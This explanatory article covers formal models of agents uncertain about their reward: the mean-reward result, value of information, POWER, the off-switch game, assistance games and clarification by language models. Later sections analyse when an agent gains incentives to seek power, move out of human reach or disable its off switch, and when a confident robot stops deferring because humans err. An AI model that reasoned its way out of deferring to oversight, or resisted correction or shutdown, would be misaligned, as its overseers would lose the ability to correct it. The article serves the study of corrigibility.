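# When agents uncertain about their reward stop maximising it: the formal models

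## Rewards, beliefs about rewards, and what counts as a departure

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from numerical feedback, a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. The agent's task is to make the sum of these numbers over time large. The standard theory takes the rule as given, but people often cannot write down the rule they have in mind. An agent may then have several candidate reward functions and some idea of how probable each is. Researchers have proposed such uncertainty as a way to build agents that ask before they act, keep options open or accept correction. Whether it has these effects depends on details of the model. In the simplest model it has none of them, because the uncertain agent behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of some other reward function.

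### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a taxi driver on a night shift, the state is the district the taxi is in and whether it carries a passenger. The actions are to wait or to drive to a neighbouring district, the transition probabilities include the chance that a passenger turns up at the station, and the reward is the money taken in each quarter of an hour, minus the cost of fuel.

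A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state: "when empty, go back to the station". The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

As Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the discount keeps an infinite sum of bounded rewards finite and favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

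Maximising expected return is a special case of maximising expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how strongly someone prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unburdened 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. One can freely change only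 the unit, by multiplying every utility by the same positive number, and the zero point, by adding the same constant to each.

In the models that follow, a reward function represents a goal that the agent is meant to optimise. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) adopts this reading but adds that it can mislead, because reward in the training of a real system may be better understood as a signal that reinforces whatever computation led to it. It is also an open question which goals a reward function can express. The "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out the axioms that preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. The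 limitation that matters most for uncertain agents comes from *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which argues that writing goals as a reward function excludes goals that are incomparable or incommensurable with one another.

### A belief over candidate rewards

A model of reward uncertainty replaces the MDP's reward function with a set of candidate rewards, each with a probability. These probabilities are the agent's prior. Turner and colleagues give the example of an empty restaurant, where what the cook should prepare depends on a customer who has not yet ordered, and the cook has only an idea of which orders are likely.

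Such probabilities can describe a reward that is itself random, or one that is fixed but only partly known to the agent. Hutter (2003) makes this point in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* about whole environments, including their rewards. The formula for expected reward is the same in both cases, so the arithmetic below applies whether a coin toss selects the reward or an employer has a settled wish that the agent does not know.

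The numbers can come from demonstrations of the task, people's preferences between demonstrations, or a hand-written proxy reward that the agent treats as a clue to the real one (*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, 2021). Such data seldom single out one candidate. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes an expert who moves among four states and keeps returning to s₁. From s₁ the expert's usual action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ and s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s₁ itself, but someone who valued s₂ or s₃ would also keep returning to s₁, because it leads to both.

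Their method weighs the candidate rewards with Bayes' rule. The probability of a reward R after the observations is proportional to its prior probability times exp(α × ΣQ). Here Q is the highest return still obtainable under R after an action the expert took, and the sum runs over the observed actions. α expresses confidence in the expert's competence, so a higher α lowers the probability of candidates under which the expert's actions would have been mistakes.

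### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Suppose an agent must choose once among three actions, A, B and C, and there are two candidate rewards, R1 and R2. In the restaurant, A might be a steak, B a fish and C a soup that everyone finds acceptable but nobody loves.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under R1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Pay under R2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean pay at even odds | 5 | 5 | 6 |
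| Mean pay if R1 has probability 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 6 |

At even odds the agent picks C, even though C is not the best action under either candidate. In general, if R1 has probability p, the mean rewards of A, B and C are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 6, so the agent picks A when p is above 0.6, B when p is below 0.4, and C in between. An agent that adopted the most likely candidate would instead pick A at p = 0.55, which has a mean reward of 5.5, compared with 6 for C.

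The agent chooses C because its reward of 6 is higher than the mean of 5 for A and B, not because uncertainty makes the agent cautious. If C gave a reward of 4 under both candidates instead, the means at even odds would be 5, 5 and 4. The agent would then take A or B, accepting an even chance of getting nothing when it could have had 4 for certain.

The same holds in problems with many steps, and the proof is short. Fix a policy π and let N(s) be the expected number of visits that π makes to state s, with a visit at time t counting γᵗ. The value of π under a reward R is then a weighted sum over states:

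V(π, R) = Σ N(s) × R(s)

Average both sides over the candidate rewards, and write M(s) for the mean of the candidates' rewards at s:

E[V(π, R)] = Σ N(s) × E[R(s)] = Σ N(s) × M(s) = V(π, M)

The middle step moves N(s) outside the average. That is legitimate because N(s) is the same number whichever candidate is right: the reward does not affect the transitions, and the policy receives no information about the reward. The equation holds for every such policy. So ranking policies by expected return over the prior and ranking them by return under the mean reward M give the same ranking, with the same policy at the top. (Where rewards depend on actions too, pairs of state and action take the place of states.)

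This is essentially Ramachandran and Amir's proof. They state their theorem in terms of loss, the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent gets. The best achievable value does not depend on the agent's policy, so minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected return, both for a single starting state and for the sum of the gaps over all starting states. Their wording also covers other ways of combining the gaps, such as taking the largest, but the last step of the proof fails for these. An agent minimising its expected largest gap can do better with a policy whose errors at different states occur under the same candidate reward. Nothing below depends on the stronger version of the theorem.

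*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a more general proof, for continuous state spaces and any distribution over rewards, provided that the rewards are bounded and that the problem either has a discount factor below 1 or ends after a fixed number of steps. It also applies the result by training a neural network to predict the mean reward from someone's behaviour, then using an ordinary learning algorithm to maximise the prediction. Predicting the mean averages out any remaining uncertainty about the reward before policy training begins. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in place, but the only behaviour available for inferring the reward was an arm reaching toward the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward closed about 82 per cent of the initial distance to the goal, against 90 per cent for policies trained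 on the true reward.

The result requires only that the agent will get no more evidence about its reward. The agent may already have studied a thousand demonstrations and formed a belief from them, as long as it then acts on the mean of that belief. The spread of the belief doesn't matter. An agent that thinks R1 and R2 equally likely will make the same choice, in every situation the theorem covers, as an agent certain that the rewards for A, B and C are 5, 5 and 6. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat this equivalence as well known and state the assumption behind it, which is that the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

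A less visible assumption is that the candidates share a scale. If every payment under R2 is doubled, R2 taken alone still recommends the same action, because changing the unit of a single reward function doesn't affect its recommendations. But at even odds the means for A, B and C are now 5, 10 and 9, so the agent picks B instead of C. Doubling R2 has the same effect on the choice as raising its odds from even to two to one. Philosophers face the same difficulty when comparing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nothing in Alice's preferences or in Bob's makes her 10 equal to his. Candidate rewards that come from different people, or from different learning methods, raise this problem too, and a prior over them does not solve it. Someone has to decide how much one unit of R1 is worth in units of R2, and that decision can determine which action the agent takes.

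### Two kinds of departure

The agent that picks C is still maximising a reward, since C is the best action under the mean reward, though an observer who knew only R1 and R2 might conclude otherwise. Defining a departure from reward maximisation takes some care, because it is easy to construct a reward that a given policy maximises. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that any policy that assigns a single action to each state is optimal for a reward that gives +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other. Every policy, including those that randomise, maximises a constant reward.

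A *departure from a fixed reward* is behaviour that maximises no fixed reward on the original states, meaning the states of the decision problem before they are extended to include the agent's evidence about the reward. Here, maximising a reward means doing better under it than the alternatives. If ties counted, every behaviour would maximise a constant reward, and nothing would be a departure. In a finite, discounted MDP, every fixed reward has an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state. Behaviour that varies with the agent's evidence while the original state stays the same, or that depends on a coin toss, can therefore equal the best such policy but never beat it.

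Suppose a waiter tells the cook which of R1 and R2 is right before the cook starts. The best plan is then to make A after one message and B after the other. This pays 10 for certain, compared with a mean of 6 for the best fixed dish. No fixed reward on the three dishes would make this plan better than always making the same dish. If A paid more than B, the cook should always make A, and if they paid the same, the cook could ignore the waiter at no loss. The proof fails here because the number of times the cook makes A now differs between the candidates, so it can't be taken outside the average. Multiplying the average frequency of each dish by its mean pay gives ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5. The other 5 comes from the correlation between what the cook makes and what it pays.

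But this cook still maximises expected reward in the standard sense, once the message is added to the state. Murphy describes the general construction, the belief-state MDP, in which the state includes the agent's probabilities over the unknown quantities. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities as observations come in, and the reward at each step is the mean under the current belief. For a slot machine with an unknown pay-out rate, two counts, wins and losses, are enough to represent the belief. In this enlarged problem the agent is again an ordinary maximiser, and the mean reward it maximises changes with the evidence.

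Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, study a case where the difference matters in practice. Each episode begins with a random draw from several reward models. The agent is never told which model was drawn, but the rewards it receives are clues. One application is a website whose visitors want different things. Kwon and colleagues note that even with only two reward models, the average reward model is not enough to find the optimal policy, which depends on the whole sequence of earlier rewards. For the two-model case, they prove that the number of episodes a learner needs grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs, because it has to estimate correlations between rewards at different pairs as well as their averages. The objective throughout is expected reward, yet the behaviour departs from every fixed reward on the original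 states.

A *departure from expected reward* is behaviour that comes from a rule other than maximising expected reward under the agent's beliefs. Consider an agent that looks only at the lowest reward each action could bring. That is 0 for A and B and 6 for C, so the agent picks C whatever the probabilities of the candidate rewards. When R1 has probability 0.9, it gives up 3 units of expected reward compared with A. But an agent maximising the fixed reward (5, 5, 6) would also pick C, so either departure can occur without the other. They can also occur together. Suppose an agent draws one candidate reward at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as though it were true. When R1 has probability 0.9, the agent picks A nine times in ten and B otherwise. Its expected reward is 8.2, compared with 9 for always picking A, and no fixed reward favours randomising over choosing the best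 single action.

The distinction matters because the two departures need different defences and last for different lengths of time. If an agent consults people only because it expects to learn something useful, its behaviour can be defended with the ordinary argument for maximising expected utility, plus a claim that it has the right prior and a sound model of its evidence. It has less reason to consult people as it becomes more certain of its reward. In the three-action example, once R1 has reached a probability of 1, the waiter's message is worth nothing to the cook. An agent that goes by the lowest reward, however, keeps choosing C as long as R2 remains on its list, whether R2's probability is one in ten or one in a million. Defending this agent means defending the rule itself, which requires explaining why anyone should give up so much expected reward to guard against such a remote case.

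A single choice often doesn't reveal which kind of agent made it. At even odds, the expected-reward agent and the lowest-pay agent both pick C, and we can tell them apart only by changing the odds or the available evidence. So if a report says an agent "acts cautiously because it is uncertain", we need to know the rule that produced the caution before we can tell whether the agent has stopped maximising expected reward. Some policies can't be justified by any belief, and the later discussion of which kinds of agent these models can describe includes a test for which policies can.

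### The assumptions that carry the result

The mean-reward result depends on assumptions that are easy to miss in its three-line proof. The models in the literature differ mainly in which of these assumptions they drop.

- Evidence about the reward may still arrive, and then a policy that responds to it can beat every policy that does not, as in the off-switch game, where a person's decision to switch a robot off tells the robot something about what the person wants.
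- The agent may be able to influence that evidence, which can give it a reason to steer its own learning toward a reward that is easy to collect.
- The decision rule may be something other than an expectation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, counts risk aversion among the four major challenges to the view that expected utility captures all rational preference.
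- The reward may be untrustworthy, so that a policy which does well by the agent's own numbers does badly by the true ones, as happened with *Supervised Reward Inference* when the training data missed regions that a policy went on to explore and the inferred reward had false peaks there.
- The candidates may have no weights, whether because nobody can supply probabilities or because the rewards have no common scale, and in that case there is no mean reward to maximise.

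## Keeping options open and deferring to a human

The cook in the three-action example gets more reward when the waiter reports the customer's order first. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore make some effort to hear the report. How much effort it makes depends on how much the report would increase its expected reward, which it can calculate in advance.

### What an answer is worth

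A cook who knows the right reward always earns 10. A cook who doesn't know it earns the best of 10p, 10(1 − p) and 6, where p is the probability of R1. The difference between the two is the most that an answer can be worth:

value of a perfect answer = 10 − max(10p, 10(1 − p), 6)

This value is 4 at even odds and 1 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If asking loses something, such as some of the customer's patience, the cook should ask whenever the loss is smaller than this value.

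Information has value only to the extent that it may change what the agent does, and it has less value when it is unreliable. Suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely and the waiter is right four times in five. After either message, the cook gives the reward the waiter named a probability of 0.8 and expects 8 from the matching dish, 2 more than from C, so the message is worth 2. If the waiter is right only three times in five, the cook expects 6 from the matching dish, which is no better than C, and the message is worth nothing. If R1 has a probability of 0.9 from the start, even the more reliable waiter's message is worth nothing, because the cook still gives R1 a probability of 0.69 after hearing "R2", and A remains the best dish.

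The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value for an agent of the standard kind. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back further, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Suppose an agent must choose one of a finite set of acts f, and can first make an observation whose possible results e exclude one another and cover every case. Writing E for expected utility, the theorem is:

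Σ P(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

The left side is the expected utility of observing first and choosing afterwards, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. To prove the inequality, let f* be the best act now. After any result, the best act given that result is at least as good as f*. Averaging the value of f* over all the results gives its value now, so the left side is at least as large as the right. It is strictly larger unless a single act is best after every result.

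*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will still do so after the observation. It must also be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, replacing each probability P(x) with P(x | e) on learning e. The observation must carry no penalty and must leave the available acts and their utilities unchanged. A waiter whose questions change what the customer wants would break this last condition. The evidence need not be reliable, because the agent chooses after observing and can disregard a report it distrusts.

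### Waiting to learn the true reward

Sometimes an agent cannot ask about its reward but expects to learn it later. Turner and colleagues model an agent that receives the whole true reward function at a random time t. Before then it learns nothing about the reward, and its actions don't affect t. Afterwards, it does best by following an optimal policy for the reward it now knows. The remaining question is how it should act before t.

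Their main theorem splits the value of any such behaviour into two parts. With M(s) for the mean reward at state s, as before, and sᵢ for the state at step i:

value = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γⁱ M(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)]

The sum runs from step 0 to step t. The factor 1 − γ only sets the scale, so that a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a value of 1. POWER is an average over the candidate rewards:

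POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, R) is the highest return obtainable from s if R is the true reward. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent already in s can no longer affect the reward for being there. A state therefore has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well under many of the candidate rewards, once it knew which was the true one.

Before the message, only the mean reward matters, as it does for any agent without evidence. Afterwards, the agent follows the best policy for whichever candidate reward turns out to be true, so its expected return is the average of the candidates' best returns. This average is higher than the best return on the mean reward whenever the candidates have different best policies.

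If the expected wait grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the agent does best by maximising the mean reward. If either the mean reward or POWER is the same in every state, only the other matters.

The calculation becomes simple when the agent has the same chance p of learning the reward at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that the best behaviour before the message is then an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP with the reward

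R′(s) = (1 − p) × M(s) + p × E[V\*(s, R)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. They recommend a constant chance for designers who know only how long, on average, a correction will take, because it builds in no further assumptions about the timing. It also saves a great deal of computation, since planning under hidden information is in general far harder than solving an MDP.

The cook can illustrate the formula. Suppose the cook can keep the kitchen free, which earns nothing, or commit it for good to A, B or C. From the next step on, the chosen dish pays its amount from the three-action example at every step. The odds are even and γ is 0.9. Committing to C is then worth 6 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 54. A free kitchen is worth 90 at the moment the order arrives, because the cook can start the right dish and earn 10 at every later step. Waiting for the order is worth

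90pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

which is about 74 if p is 0.5 and about 43 if p is 0.1. The two plans break even at p = 1/6. So the cook should keep the kitchen idle if the order will take fewer than six steps on average, and otherwise should commit to C. A more patient cook, with γ = 0.99, should wait up to 66 steps on average. An idle kitchen earns nothing under R1 or R2, so its whole value lies in what the cook can do with it later.

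Until the order arrives, this cook maximises a fixed reward, R′. Once it arrives, the cook no longer maximises a fixed reward, because it makes A in some cases and B in others from the same free kitchen.

#### Why the same formula rewards gathering power

The formula rewards gaining new options as well as keeping existing ones. A second kitchen, a larger budget or a longer working life would raise the best obtainable return under nearly every order a customer might place, so each raises POWER. In an equivalent form of the reward given by Turner and colleagues, the agent earns the mean reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss in its average best obtainable return, compared with a reference policy such as doing nothing. If that average has risen instead, the loss is negative and the agent receives a bonus.

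Agents that are certain of their goals have a similar incentive. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation. Uncertainty doesn't remove this incentive, because an agent that averages the best returns over many candidate reward functions gives weight to whatever those functions have in common, including the usefulness of resources.

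Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it, or might move out of their reach. Their model cannot represent either danger, because the message arrives at a random time regardless of where the agent is or what it has done. The agent is therefore not penalised for moving out of reach. A designer who wanted it to stay within reach would have to make the message's arrival depend on the agent's behaviour.

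Their experiments concern a related method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP penalises an agent for raising or lowering its ability to achieve each of a set of randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing. In one small gridworld, an agent that takes the direct route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner and cannot retrieve it. In another, the agent may bump into a person walking back and forth. Each agent had 20 steps, and the true reward was revealed at step 10.

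Across 1,000 random true rewards, AUP scored higher than an ordinary reward maximiser in 78 per cent of cases in the crate world, but in only 49 per cent in the other world, where the median difference was almost zero. AUP scored 472 and 495 points higher when the true reward penalised the side effect itself, and only 2 and 20 points lower when the experimenters reversed the sign of that reward.

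These results support the idea that preserving abilities leaves room for later correction. They don't test the formula, since nobody has derived AUP as a solution to the delayed-learning problem. A variant that penalised only gains in ability, and rewarded the agent for losing ability, behaved the same as AUP in both worlds, so worlds this small cannot show whether an agent should treat a gain in ability as a benefit or a harm.

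### The off-switch game

In the delayed-learning model, the agent receives the message whatever it does, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot decides whether to hear from a human at all. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

1. The robot chooses among three moves. It can act at once, which yields U; it can switch itself off, which yields 0; or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting.
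2. If the robot has deferred, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. Both players aim for the best possible outcome for the human.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U) × U]. The incentive to defer, D, is the gap between that and the better of the robot's other two moves:

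D = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is zero or more, so deferring yields max(U, 0). This is never less than U or 0, so its expectation is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore, D cannot be negative.

The same reasoning gives the size of the incentive. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids the harm in the cases where U is negative. Compared with switching off, it secures the benefit in the cases where U is positive. D is the smaller of these two amounts:

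D = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U, both amounts are above zero and deferring is strictly the best move. This holds even if the robot is nearly sure its action is good.

Neth works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10, the midpoint, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, with an average value of 30, and a 40 per cent chance that she declines, which yields 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and D is 18 − 10 = 8. The formula for D gives the same answer, since the expected harm avoided is 0.4 × 20 = 8. If consulting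 Alice reduced the value of deferring by more than 8, Rob should book without asking.

If Rob's belief were instead uniform between 5 and 15, the booking would still be worth 10 on average, but Alice would approve it in every case, so D would be 0. The two assistants have the same mean but behave differently because only the one with the wider spread of beliefs has something to learn from Alice.

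Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a robot whose belief about an action's value follows a bell curve. The incentive to defer, D, grows with the standard deviation σ and shrinks quickly as the mean moves away from zero in either direction. D is about 0.40σ when the mean is zero, 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation away, and 0.008σ when it is two. If the human is rational, the incentive is never negative, but for a confident robot it may be too small to outweigh even a slight drawback of asking.

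The incentive to defer depends on a connection between the human's decision and U. Suppose the switch worked at random and let the action through with a fixed probability q. Deferring would be worth q × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of U also learns nothing from the human's decision. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot is indifferent between deferring and its best alternative, and if it expects the human to make any mistake that would reduce utility, it prefers not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to make agents accept shutdown, by adding terms to a known utility function, had also achieved indifference at best.

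Like the cook who acts on the waiter's message, the deferring robot maximises expected reward in the enlarged problem, where the state includes the human's answer, even though it does not maximise any single fixed reward. It does not value obedience or the off switch for their own sake.

The result resembles Good's theorem, with the human's answer as the evidence. In Good's setting, however, the agent makes its own choice after seeing the evidence, whereas a robot that defers has handed over the choice and cannot disregard a bad answer. Human error can therefore make deferring worse than acting.

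### Assistance games at scale

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and share one reward function, whose parameters only the human can see. If we hold the human's policy fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the reward parameters, and the human's actions give evidence about them.

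For years researchers could solve such games only when they had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

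An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. Even after adjustments, it contributed only 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then chooses the assistant's actions by trying out sequences of them against those estimates. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

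The method needs a model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models and chose one that combined search with imitation of recorded play by five people. They used it as the simulated human when comparing their assistant with two others, which were trained in ways that resemble the training of language models. One had learned to predict a builder's next action. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human helper.

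| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction of the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the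 others.

This is good evidence that an agent can act well on a belief over an enormous set of goals, but weaker evidence that reward uncertainty made the assistant helpful. PPO failed with the same hidden goals and the same shared reward, so much of the gain came from the planning method. The human also conveyed the goal by building, and the experiment included neither an off switch nor a way to ask a question.

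In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to give PPO a clearer signal. They point out that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The model of the human also determines whether a correction can take effect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot and a human taking turns to build one of two shapes, X or Y. At one point, X requires the next block to go at the side, while Y needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

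The robot interprets each human move as if the human were building alone. It therefore expects a side move with certainty if the goal is X and with probability 1/2 if the goal is Y, so seeing a side move doubles the odds of X. If the robot initially gives Y a probability above 2/3, it still considers Y more likely after a side move. It then responds to a side move by placing a block on top, and to a top move by placing one at the side. Both responses complete Y, so a human who wants X cannot prevent that outcome with either move.

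Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace this robot with one that expects the human to choose moves partly to communicate. They prove that in a certain class of games, a single round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of strategies, and the human can then convey any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Both robots maximise expected reward under their beliefs, but only the second models the human in a way that lets the available moves convey the goal.

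### Language models that decide whether to ask

A language model is in a similar position when a user's request is vague, because it can act on its best guess or ask a question first. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 models discover what a simulated user wants. A user who wants a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The model can continue the conversation without limit before committing to an answer, and the test then checks which of 15 candidate tasks it ranks first.

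On average, the models put the right task first in 22 per cent of shopping cases, 28 per cent of professional tasks and 32 per cent of command-line tasks. Guessing would give 7 per cent, and human participants reached 48 per cent. Newer models have since replaced these, and the experimenters ran them with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

Premature commitment explains part of the failure. GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns on average. But Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, took six to eight turns and was correct about as often. A longer conversation helps only if the questions separate the candidates and the model uses the answers. The results do not count against the off-switch theorem, because these models were not built to maximise expected reward over a belief about the user's goal.

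Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that does attempt this calculation. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several hypotheses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the answers, revises the weights, and estimates how good the best action would be. The assistant asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for the exchange, is better than the expected result of acting now.

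They tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as cooking breakfast for someone who has an unstated preference for non-dairy milk. It satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of the preferences, against 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Some of that lead came from REVOIR's access to descriptions of other users. Without them it satisfied 50 to 52 per cent, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

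In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty, even when this wouldn't affect the final answer. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, these methods came close to REVOIR's accuracy but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. This fits the unreliable waiter example, in which a message can shift the cook's beliefs without changing the dish. When users could correct an answer after receiving it, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, because it could also learn by answering and being corrected. These tests also used simulated users, and REVOIR considers only one question ahead.

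Training can also produce this kind of trade-off, without an explicit calculation each time. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant numerical penalties for asking a question and for each word. They trained it in conversations with a simulated user to maximise accuracy minus those penalties. The assistant also adapted to penalties it had not seen in training.

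An agent may ask for permission even when it has no uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game by letting an agent choose repeatedly between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. The agent defers because of penalties that the designer sets, not because of a belief over candidate rewards. If these penalties give the game a suitable structure and make asking a burden for the agent, then a switch from asking to acting that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. Overman and Bayati trained two 30-billion-parameter language models to play the two roles in simulated tool-use tasks. The pair learned to ask and to oversee at the risky steps, which reduced safety violations.

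## When an uncertain agent does not defer

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of an action's value U never does worse by deferring to the human, provided that the human knows U and makes no mistakes. Real supervisors misread proposals, press the wrong button and change their minds. Once the robot allows for this, deferring can reduce its expected reward, so a robot that maximises expected reward will sometimes go ahead without asking.

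### How much human error deference can survive

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the robot's choice to five numbers. Three of them come from the robot's belief about the action: the probability p that U is zero or more, the average gain G when it is, and the average loss L when it isn't (written as a positive number). The other two describe the human: the probability w of wrongly stopping a good action, and the probability r of rightly stopping a bad one. Switching off yields 0, and the robot's other two moves are worth

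acting = pG − (1 − p)L

deferring = p(1 − w)G − (1 − p)(1 − r)L

because, under deference, a good action helps only if the human lets it through, and so does a bad action's harm. Subtracting one line from the other shows that acting beats deferring when

p × w × G > (1 − p) × r × L

The left side is the benefit lost through the human's mistakes, and the right side is the harm prevented by the human's correct decisions. (The condition printed in the paper mixes up some probabilities. It requires the sum of two terms to be positive, but neither term can be positive, so it could never favour acting.) By the same reasoning, switching off is better than deferring when the harm from wrong approvals, (1 − p)(1 − r)L, is greater than the benefit from right ones, p(1 − w)G.

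Neth describes a second hotel, for which even a small chance of error by Alice makes deferring the worse choice. Rob's belief about the booking's value to Alice is uniform between −10 and 90, so p is 0.9, G is 45 and L is 5. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice never errs, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a unit more. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better by booking without asking once ε is above 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. For the earlier hotel, where Rob's belief ran from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Rob should still ask even if Alice is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

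When errors are equally likely in both directions and the robot leans towards acting, the break-even error rate is

(1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L)

The human error rate that the robot will tolerate is close to one half when the expected harm and benefit nearly balance, and it falls towards zero as the expected harm shrinks. A robot therefore tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring, so the result holds even if a rate above 1 per cent is too pessimistic.

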